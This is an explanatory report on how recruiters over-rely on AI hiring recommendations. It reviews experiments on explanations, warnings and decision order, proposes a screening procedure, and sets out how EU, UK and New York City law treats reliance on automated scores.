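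In each experiment, one group worked without advice. The other groups saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was wrong for about a quarter of the CVs, chosen at random.

The first two experiments compared advice from "AI-Hire", a fictitious program, with the same advice from a new colleague called Julia Schmid. The other three used only AI advice and tested two kinds of explanation. A heatmap coloured words in the CV, with darker shades for those that mattered more to the software. A bar chart showed how far the applicant met each criterion, in green if fully and in red if not. The table gives the percentage of right decisions:

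| Participants | Explanation | No advice | AI advice alone | AI advice explained | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | None | 68.2 | 67.4 | – | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| 242 HR employees | None | 68.2 | 68.1 | – | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| 328 students | Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| 143 students | Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
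| 320 students | Bar chart | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The last two columns combine everyone who received advice, including advice from the colleague in the first two experiments.

Participants accepted between 37% and 44% of the wrong recommendations. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, since people without advice were wrong on 27% to 32% of the CVs. Wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by about 9 to 12 percentage points. Right advice raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but it was three times as common, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in most of the experiments.

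Whether the advice came from the colleague or the software made little difference. Students did slightly better with the colleague's advice, but the gap was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as attitudes to AI. The HR employees showed no such gap, and they accepted wrong advice about as often as the students did.

Explanations did not reliably help people reject wrong advice. The published regressions imply that when participants had 60 seconds per CV, they rejected about 59% of wrong advice without a heatmap and 65% with one. Without a time limit, rejection fell from 67% to 60% with a heatmap. For the bar charts, the rates were 64% without them and 65% with them. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The experiment without a time limit was small, with 95 people receiving advice, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either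 direction.

Participants partly sensed which recommendations were wrong, rating them lower on average on a scale that combined trust and usefulness. But they rated the wrong recommendations they followed about as highly as the right ones they followed, which suggests that they had not noticed the mistakes.

The bar charts made participants about a third of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, and hardly changed their confidence when it was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt surer because they spotted errors more easily. However, their accuracy on the CVs with wrong advice barely improved, so much of the extra confidence was probably unjustified.

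The experiments provide limited evidence about recruiters. All the HR employees took part in an experiment that showed no explanations, so the results for heatmaps and bar charts come from students. Participants also had to apply strict criteria and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Recruiters with more at stake might study an explanation more closely, although unlimited time did not help the students.

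### Showing a language model's reasoning

Many chatbots now display reasoning before they answer. This could help a recruiter who has information the model lacks, because she can see which information the model used.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people, about 60% of whom had some hiring experience. Applicants had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The right answer came from a formula that weighted these scores 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so personality fit counted most. Participants had to learn the weights from ten past hiring decisions.

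In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, as did the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit, which, according to the instructions, the model did not have. In every round, they decided alone, saw the model's recommendation and then decided again. They earned money for each correct decision but did not learn the answers during the rounds.

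One group saw only the recommendation. The others also saw either one short line of reasoning or a longer version with three arguments.

For example, the model recommended against hiring an applicant who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. Its explanation was that the employer had rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education, so hiring a less educated applicant would be hard to justify. The longer version added that the only past hire with a 1 for education had a 5 for experience.

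These statements are accurate. But the ten past cases also included two people with a 3 for education and a 2 for experience, one hired and one rejected, so something else must have affected the decisions. Suppose the new applicant scores 5 for personality fit and the rejected person scored 2. Their weighted totals are then:

new applicant: 1 × 1 + 1.2 × 3 + 1.5 × 5 = 12.1

rejected person: 1 × 4 + 1.2 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 10.6

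The new applicant is stronger than the one rejected earlier, so that rejection is no longer a reason to turn her down. A participant could work this out roughly from the past cases, but only by considering a score that is missing from the model's argument.

Instead, people who saw the reasoning agreed with the model more often:

| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
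| Agreed with the model, personality fit added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone relied on the model less once they had information it lacked, and their decisions improved considerably. But when they could see the model's reasoning, they agreed with it in about four more of every 100 decisions. Longer reasoning had no clear further effect. Chen and colleagues call this agreement "trust", but it measures behaviour, and they did not report how participants' opinion of the model changed.

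The researchers conclude that the reasoning led participants to use less of their own knowledge. The accuracy figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because the reasoning had also improved accuracy slightly in the first 20 rounds. Suppose one group improves from 70% to 88% and another from 73% to 88%. The second group gains three points less, but both end up equally accurate. Participants who saw the reasoning also agreed more often with a model that lacked the most important score, which is better evidence of a problem.

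Chen and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning heavily, using a prompt to condense it into three arguments for the final decision and then cutting it further for the short version. A language model's raw reasoning often includes doubts and changes of direction, but participants saw arguments for only one side. Seeing the model's doubts might have given them more reason to disagree.

### Highlighting words that reveal gender

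Employers may also hope that explanations will expose bias. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this on 600 members of the public, using the same collection of online biographies as Peng and colleagues. Participants read 14 biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI gave the right answer for eight. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, with three women who were professors labelled as teachers and three men who were teachers labelled as professors.

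Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. One group saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while another saw words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". The highlights came from two real models, which made identical recommendations for these 14 people.

Participants were right 59% of the time with no explanation, 57% when the explanation highlighted job-related words and 58% when it highlighted gendered words. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* These extra overrides were no more accurate.

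Yet the gendered highlights made the outcomes more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. The gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, while the job-related highlights widened it.

A gap can shrink in this way even if no one gets better at spotting mistakes. The AI labeled six of the women as teachers, but three of them were professors. Suppose a participant suspects bias and overrides two of the six labels at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and makes a new one, so she is still right about three of the six women. She now misses two professors instead of three, and mislabels one teacher as a professor.

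That result may be fairer if being overlooked for a professor's job is the more serious harm. But it doesn't show that she can recognise a wrong recommendation, and if the tool made fewer mistakes about women, the same suspicion would do more harm.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.5 when they were gendered, although the recommendations were the same. Those who gave it the lowest ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. Their overrides were no more likely to be right when they thought the AI was unfair. A vendor could therefore make a biased tool look fair by highlighting only job-related words, and recruiters would probably override it less often.

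### Changing how the advice looks

The way a tool presents a recommendation could affect how often a recruiter follows it, even when the presentation adds no information about whether the recommendation is right. For example, a tool can describe the same applicant as having an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure, and it can present itself as a person or a machine.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, recruited 750 people in the United States and Britain to decide which business school graduates to interview. After five practice candidates, participants judged ten more, each shown with an AI's estimate of the chance of success, the chance of failure or both. The AI appeared as "Maya" with a photograph of a woman, as "ZAX-D2" with a picture of a robot, or only as "AI".

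The wording had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the grades and work experience on the screen drew attention away from the wording. The AI's appearance also had no detectable effect across all participants. The 360 who passed both attention checks agreed with Maya about four percentage points less often than with the plain AI. This difference is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.099) and appears in only one of three versions of the analysis, so it may well be chance.

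The experiment also did not check whether people saw Maya as more human. It gives employers no reason to expect that a friendly face will make recruiters follow a tool's recommendations more. Because it measured agreement rather than accuracy, it cannot show whether recruiters would follow the right ones.

### Where explanations seem to have helped

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for white and Black prisoners fell from 27 percentage points when deciding alone to 17 with advice and 11 with advice and the chart. The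 gap between men and women fell similarly.

Chance could produce this whole pattern, because smaller samples tend to produce larger gaps and each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Someone with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps Daish and colleagues found are no larger than these, although they had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results.

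They also report that decisions to deny parole became more accurate, rising from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with the chart. This is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Half of the prisoners had gone on to reoffend, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of all their denials must have been right. The 45% is an average of participants' individual percentages, some of which are based on very few denials. The advice was right only half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts, so neither could have helped participants identify which recommendations to reject.

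A more convincing example comes from data analysis. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments in which a chatbot made claims about a dataset. Some participants could open a citation beside each claim to see the steps and results behind it. People tended to rate right claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, with citations than with no explanation. For wrong claims, citations also worked better than showing the code, probably because the steps were easier to follow. The experiments measured what people believed about the claims, not whether they would act on those beliefs.

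*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that separated the effects of several features of a chatbot's answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot linked to sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Contradictions help because readers can notice them without knowing the right answer.

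These studies differ from the hiring experiments in what they gave people to check. Cecil and colleagues' heatmaps showed which parts of a CV the software had used but not the resulting assessment, while their bar charts showed the assessment of each criterion without pointing to the evidence. A hiring tool could show both by stating "six years in quality management" and linking the claim to the relevant lines. A recruiter could then follow the link and find within seconds that two of those years were an internship in sales, which would be a good reason to reject the recommendation.

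None of the hiring experiments described here tested such links. Links would be most useful when a tool has misread the CV. They would not have helped with the night shifts or the missing personality score, because a link can only lead to evidence the tool used. To catch those errors, a recruiter has to compare the explanation with her own list of what the job requires.

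## Which changes to the task reduce unthinking acceptance?

Explanations have seldom helped people catch a hiring tool's mistakes, but employers can also change how recruiters use its advice. They can ask recruiters to judge each applicant before seeing a score, warn them that the tool makes errors, or make them pause before accepting a recommendation. In the hiring experiments described here, some of these changes led people to check more or feel better about their choices, but did not clearly lead them to choose better applicants. Results were more promising for science questions and medical diagnosis, where people learned the right answer after every decision.

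### Advice before or after the recruiter's own judgement

A recruiter who sees a high score before she opens a CV may read the CV for reasons to agree with the score. If she sees the score only after making up her mind, it cannot influence her first reading, but she has to read every application.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, compared the two arrangements in a laboratory experiment with 122 people in Germany, 71% of them students. Participants played a hiring manager filling sales posts at a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds they chose one of six applicants, each with a recorded self-presentation of about a minute. The researchers had written two strong, two middling and two weak applicants for every round, and a supposedly automated ranking sorted them correctly into groups A, B and C.

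One group never saw the ranking, and another saw it before listening to the recordings. The third group listened and made a choice, then saw the ranking and could change that choice.

| | No advice | Advice first | Advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, rounds 1–3 | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Seconds per choice, round 1 | 423 | 442 | 466 |
| Seconds per choice, round 5 | 277 | 260 | 274 |
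| Satisfaction with the decision (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Rise in confidence about this task (1–7 scale) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rise in confidence about hiring in general (1–7 scale) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Neither arrangement clearly improved decisions. The two groups with advice did slightly better in the first three rounds, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the last two rounds almost everyone chose an A applicant, so a benefit could not have shown up there.

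Showing the ranking first did not save a significant amount of time either. Langer and colleagues suggest that participants still wanted to verify an unfamiliar system. In the first three rounds, people who saw the ranking first passed over both A applicants 17% of the time, even though the ranking was correct.

The clearest differences were in how people felt. Those who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions than the other two groups, with an effect size of 0.46. An effect size is the gap between groups divided by the typical spread between people, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium. Their self-efficacy, or belief that they could do the work well, also rose more, with effect sizes of 0.49 for the task and 0.51 for hiring in general. The satisfaction result calls for some caution because the researchers had originally registered a different prediction, that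 seeing the ranking first would make people less satisfied.

Participants may have felt better because the ranking matched their first choice in 84% of cases, which they seem to have taken as feedback on their performance. That was reasonable because the ranking was always right. But ordinary tools are sometimes wrong, and a recruiter who makes the same mistake as the software would also see agreement and might become more confident in a poor choice.

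Because the ranking was never wrong, the experiment could not measure overreliance. Evidence from other tasks suggests that deciding first helps only partly. In the reanalysis of re-arrest predictions described earlier, people who committed to an answer first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study always made their own diagnosis first, and those with high trust still accepted about a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

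### Warnings, responsibility and the amount of detail

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, used a tool that made mistakes. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to fill the posts of marketing department head and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants shown on a dashboard.

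The dashboard's opening page showed how well each applicant supposedly fitted the job. Participants could click through to an applicant's background, then to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and finally to the transcript of a chat with the applicant. For each post, the researchers had planted three errors that participants could not discover from the opening page. The dashboard overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

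All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that an AI had calculated the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that participants must check all relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
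|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first post | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chat transcripts, second post | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.3* | 4.2 |

*Statistically significant difference from basic instructions.*

The warning increased some kinds of checking, with effect sizes of 0.67 for detailed pages and 0.63 for time on transcripts. But only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly, and three of those concerned the same transcripts. For the second post, warned participants spent slightly less time than the control group on applicants' background pages (244 seconds compared with 285).

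The warning did not significantly increase the number of suitable people chosen. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 0.4 applicants for each post, so a modest benefit remains possible. The task also left little room for improvement, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

Warned participants nevertheless rated their decisions about half a point higher, an effect size of 0.62. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them, so the higher rating may partly reflect extra checking. An employer that asked recruiters to rate their own decisions could easily mistake the higher rating for better hiring.

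Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking or correct choices. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when accountable for the outcome. Participants may also expect the researchers to judge them regardless of their instructions.

The experiment also varied how much detail the opening page gave. Half of the participants saw one percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on that page, 106 seconds compared with 181 for the first post (effect size 0.57) and 63 compared with 106 for the second (0.44). They did not check significantly less elsewhere, and they chose about as many suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding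 highly aggregated scores, but they did not find that a single score made decisions worse when participants could click through to the details.

### A second look at the same clicks

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, report that the same prompts had no effect on the link between how people search and how well they choose. Their sample, tasks and planted errors match those of Kupfer and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. The papers are apparently two analyses of one experiment, so an employer should not count them as independent evidence.

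Malin and colleagues tracked each participant's clicks through the dashboard. In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant never opened any applicant's details. Eighteen people made these selections, 13 of them for both posts. All 31 selections contained at least one error. This is the clearest case of unthinking acceptance in the experiment, and it happened even though there were only ten applicants and participants had several minutes to spare.

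In the other 155 selections, people who divided their views about evenly among the applicants chose better than people who concentrated on a few. Those who searched evenly also opened more pages, which accounted for part of the difference. Because participants decided for themselves how to search, the more conscientious ones may have both searched more evenly and judged more carefully.

The two papers seem to disagree about warnings because they asked different questions. Suppose a recruiter catches one extra mistake for every ten pages she opens. If a warning makes her open ten more pages, she catches another mistake, even though her rate per page hasn't changed. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether warned people opened more pages and chose better. Malin and colleagues tested whether the warning changed the link between searching and choosing well, which in this example would mean catching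 more mistakes per page, and they found no sign of that.

One result in Malin and colleagues' analysis is slightly more favourable to warnings. In the 155 selections where people opened some details, the warned group's selection quality was about five percentage points higher than the control group's, after adjustment for how evenly they searched and a few other factors. Extra page views explained about 1.5 of those points. But the calculation excluded the people who opened nothing, who most needed the warning. It also treated two selections by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A warning may help people who already open some details, but neither analysis shows that it helps those who open none.

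Participants also paid most attention to the applicant whom the dashboard ranked first. That applicant was the most-viewed person for 36 participants in the first task and 20 in the second, compared with about eight if views had been spread evenly. Malin and colleagues attribute this to the AI's ranking and recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order, but they did not test either change. The first applicant in a list may attract more clicks even when the order is random. Some of the extra clicks may also have come from people learning to use the dashboard, which would explain why the number fell in the second task.

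### A bias exercise before screening

Some employers use an implicit association test in unconscious bias training. People taking the test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed on different pairings is used to infer which ideas they associate most readily. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take a five-minute version about race and social status either before or after screening résumés.

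People who took the test before choosing applicants shifted their choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13 percentage points. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0 points and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7. For poorly paid jobs, their preference for Asian applicants fell by 12.6 points. The test is meant to reduce discrimination, but it could therefore prevent some minority applicants from getting an interview.

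The evidence for the shift is mixed. The effect of task order differed between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). But direct comparisons between people who took the test first and those who took it afterwards found no significant differences, so the individual 13-point figures are unreliable. Participants who had just sorted names or faces by race may also have guessed what the study was about and adjusted their choices.

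Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the exercise made people less likely to follow biased advice and found no significant evidence that it did. Severely biased advice had typically moved choices by about 40 points, so even a real shift of 13 points would offset only part of that effect.

### Help that depends on the recruiter's trust

Warning every recruiter that a tool makes errors may lead those who already distrust a good tool to reject even more of its good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested support that changed with a person's current trust.

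When a participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI's next answer came with an argument in its favour. When it was above 8, the answer came with reasons why it might be wrong. In one version, 60 lay people answered science questions with help from a real language model, LLaMA 3.1, and half of them received this support. When their trust was high, they switched to 42% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 56% for high-trust participants without the support. When their trust was low, they rejected 44% of its right answers, compared with 65%. (As before, these figures cover only initial disagreements.)

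The timing of the support seems to have mattered. In the other experiments, people who saw the same arguments on every problem generally benefited less, and sometimes did worse than people who saw none.

A pause also reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers to science questions. When their trust was above 8, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not have this effect.

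Srinivasan and Thomason did not test their approach on hiring, and it would be hard to copy in a hiring tool. Their participants could revise their trust because they learned the right answers, which recruiters seldom do. Recruiters would also have to rate their trust repeatedly, because software could not infer it well. The researchers' best estimate from people's past interactions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust they reported.

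High trust may also be justified. If a tool is right 95% of the time and the recruiter 70%, giving her reasons to doubt it could make her decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this and suggest that future systems compare a person's trust with the AI's accuracy. An employer could make this comparison only if it knew how accurate its tool was.

### Making someone responsible for the checking

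Recruiters who are reminded of their duty still need the means to carry it out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for what a person needs to oversee an AI system. To notice a problem, she must have relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, she also needs authority, skill, willingness and enough time.

The responsibility message in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment may have affected people's willingness to check the AI's recommendations, but it did not help them recognise an unfamiliar title or a missing requirement. Outside the laboratory, an employer can also undermine the message by setting productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues warn can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

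Oversight can be divided between people who correct individual outputs as they appear and people who look for problems across many cases and can have the system changed. For example, a recruiter might notice that the tool missed one applicant's degree, but somebody else has to notice that it misses the same degree every week and ask the vendor to fix it.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on four examples, including hiring. Filling it in for hiring exposed a risk that having two official overseers would diffuse responsibility. If a recruiter and a compliance officer each assume the other is checking the rejections, nobody may check them. The exercise shows that the template can reveal a gap in a plan, but not that employers who use it catch more mistakes.

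### A screening procedure for 200 applications

An employer could combine several of these ideas. Suppose that 200 people apply to be head of marketing, and that the tool gives a yes or no for each. A screening procedure could work like this:

1. The recruiter reads an application with the tool's advice hidden and records her own yes or no against a short list of requirements.
2. The software shows its recommendation. If the two disagree, she looks at the application again.
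3. She makes a final decision and gives a reason for agreeing or disagreeing that refers to something in the application.
4. Among the real applications are some invented ones for which the employer has chosen the tool's advice and knows whether it is right. Afterwards, the recruiter learns which of the wrong recommendations she missed.

For example, a recruiter records a yes for an applicant with a Magister degree, and the tool then recommends a no because it found no degree. She reviews the application again, keeps her yes and writes "Magister not recognised as a degree". If that reason appears six times in a month, the employer has found a fault in the tool. The employer could not identify this fault from reasons such as "good fit" or "agree with AI".

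Recording a recruiter's judgement before she sees the tool's recommendation shows the employer how often she switches to the tool's answer, even if it does not improve her decisions. Adding invented applications to the real ones lets the employer check her decisions against known correct answers, which real applications almost never provide. The tool's advice should be right for some invented applications and wrong for others, so that the employer can distinguish a recruiter who spots errors from one who rejects every recommendation. The employer should tell recruiters that some applications are invented, but not which ones, and remove the invented ones before anyone draws up a shortlist. Unlike deliberately using a less accurate tool, this leaves the advice about real applicants unchanged.

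The time estimate below assumes that the recruiter already spends a minute on each of the 200 applications, about the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes that she disagrees with the tool 70 times, as in the earlier worked example. The other timings are guesses that an employer should replace with its own.

| Step | Tested in the hiring experiments described here? | Extra time |
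|---|---|---|
| Record her own judgement first (10 seconds each) | Partly, by Langer and colleagues, with a ranking that was never wrong | 33 minutes |
| Give a reason for agreeing (5 seconds for each of 130) | No | 11 minutes |
| Look again and give a reason after a disagreement (60 seconds for each of 70) | No | 70 minutes |
| Judge 20 invented applications in the same way | Kupfer and colleagues planted errors to measure decisions, not to improve them | 34 minutes |
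| Whole procedure | No | 148 minutes |

The procedure would therefore add about two and a half hours to 200 minutes of reading. If the recruiter currently reads only the 60 applications the tool recommends, it would add nearly five hours, because she would also have to read the other 140. A ten-second pause before every final decision on a real applicant would add another 33 minutes.

In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, the responsibility group expected to explain their reasoning after the task but chose no better than the other participants. This is the closest test of whether asking for reasons helps. Requiring a reason for each applicant might work differently, because recruiters would have to find evidence before moving on. But they might also get into the habit of typing the same short reason every time.

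There is more support for showing people the errors they missed, though it comes from outside hiring. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training later checked it more carefully. They suggest that employers program errors into hiring tools and point out the ones recruiters overlook, but they did not test this.

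Twenty invented applications are too few to grade one recruiter. If ten of them come with wrong advice and she catches seven, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If she caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 61% to 79%. Invented applications are also limited to errors with a clear answer, such as a missing licence. A recruiter who catches all of these may still follow a tool that undervalues people who would have done the job well.

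An employer that cannot spare the time could use the procedure for a random quarter of the applications, which would take a recruiter who already reads them all about 37 extra minutes. That would show how its recruiters use the tool, but it would do little for the applicants in the other three quarters. An employer with many recruiters could learn more by giving them all the same invented applications and randomly choosing half of them to record their own judgement first. It could then compare how many wrong recommendations each half rejects and how many right ones each half follows.

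## How does the law treat a recruiter's reliance on a recommendation?

An employer's legal duties can depend on how much its recruiters rely on a tool. In the European Union and Britain, applicants have extra rights when software makes a decision without real human involvement. In New York City, an employer needs a bias audit if its recruiters give a tool's score enough weight. A federal court in California has let a discrimination case against a software vendor go ahead because employers allegedly handed part of their hiring over to its tools.

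Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a tool recommends rejecting 800 of them. A recruiter has the authority to overrule any recommendation. She spends ten seconds on each applicant, confirms 980 of the 1,000 recommendations and finishes in under three hours.

Her speed is better evidence of whether she relies on the tool too much than her 98% agreement rate, which does not prove overreliance by itself. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters without a tool took about 20 seconds per application, and they were judging only mathematical ability. But the legal tests of reliance concern how she reaches her decisions, not whether they are correct.

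### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples include "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a person to intervene.

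An employer cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "confirm". Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful. The employer in the example could point to the 20 recommendations its recruiter changed, but it would still have to show that she considered the other 980.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 of the GDPR to companies that only supply scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a person was to repay their debts, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

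The Court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the same reasoning applies to hiring, a match score could count as a decision because of how recruiters use it, even if the vendor sells it only as advice.

In the example, at least 780 of the 800 recommended rejections stand, or 97.5%, which looks like "almost all cases". An employer should calculate this figure separately from overall agreement, which can be high even when few rejections stand. If the tool had recommended rejecting only 20 people, the recruiter could have reversed every rejection and still agreed with the tool 98% of the time. But the comparison with credit is not exact, because a recruiter usually has a CV to read as well as a score.

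The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, employers may generally let software decide alone, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

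These safeguards apply to a significant decision "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes scoring applicants for fit. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

The ICO published more detailed draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), a reviewer should:

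- assess the decision before it takes effect, taking into account the information behind it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand how the system works and where it goes wrong.

The reviewer should do this for every applicant, and the employer should keep a record of how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough. If an employer carefully reviews a random quarter of its applications, its decisions on any others that nobody properly considered are still automated. People who design or configure the software don't count as reviewers, because they do their work before anyone applies.

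The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 recruitment report, includes an example that closely resembles the ten-second recruiter. A tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click.

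By that standard, most of the 780 rejections in the example are probably solely automated too. The recruiter's involvement may have been meaningful for the applicants whose recommendations she changed, since the ICO accepts that one hiring process can contain both kinds of decision. But the guidance sets no minimum review time. Ten seconds could be enough to confirm that an applicant for a surgeon's post has no medical degree, though not to compare two careers in marketing.

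Some automatic rejections fall outside the legal rules. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in Britain. The ICO's *Key findings* treats rejections based on the answers as applying a fixed rule, because the software does not evaluate the person.

The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, and its evidence helps explain why. Employers generally required managers to look at scores on a dashboard and select candidates manually. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

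An employer in this position can either have someone properly consider every applicant, or accept that the software is deciding and provide the safeguards. The draft guidance is the regulator's interpretation and may still change. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### How much weight a score has in New York City

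New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. It covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*.

The city's 2023 rules narrowed this phrase considerably. As the law firm Perkins Coie sets out, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

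- relies solely on the tool's output
- weights the output more than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer can therefore fall outside the law by saying that its recruiters weigh the score equally with experience and education. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, though. Suppose that recruiters rate each applicant from 0 to 10 on experience and education, then add the tool's score out of 10. Nearly everyone who applies is experienced and educated, so those ratings hardly vary:

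| | Experience | Education | Tool's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Tom | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The tool changes the top-ranked candidate from Tom to Priya, even though all the criteria have equal weight. The employer could argue that the tool needs no audit, unless the city regarded it as overruling the other two ratings.

If the recruiter who decides in ten seconds looks only at the recommendation, she relies solely on it and her employer needs an audit. If she has instructions to weigh it equally with the CV, it is less clear whether an audit is needed. How often she agrees with the recommendations cannot show which factor she weighted most. An investigator would need to know whether she opened the CVs, and her employer has little reason to volunteer that.

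Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law, because it may not use such tools or may have decided that its tools fall outside the definition. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

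New York City has not done much to check whether companies comply. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

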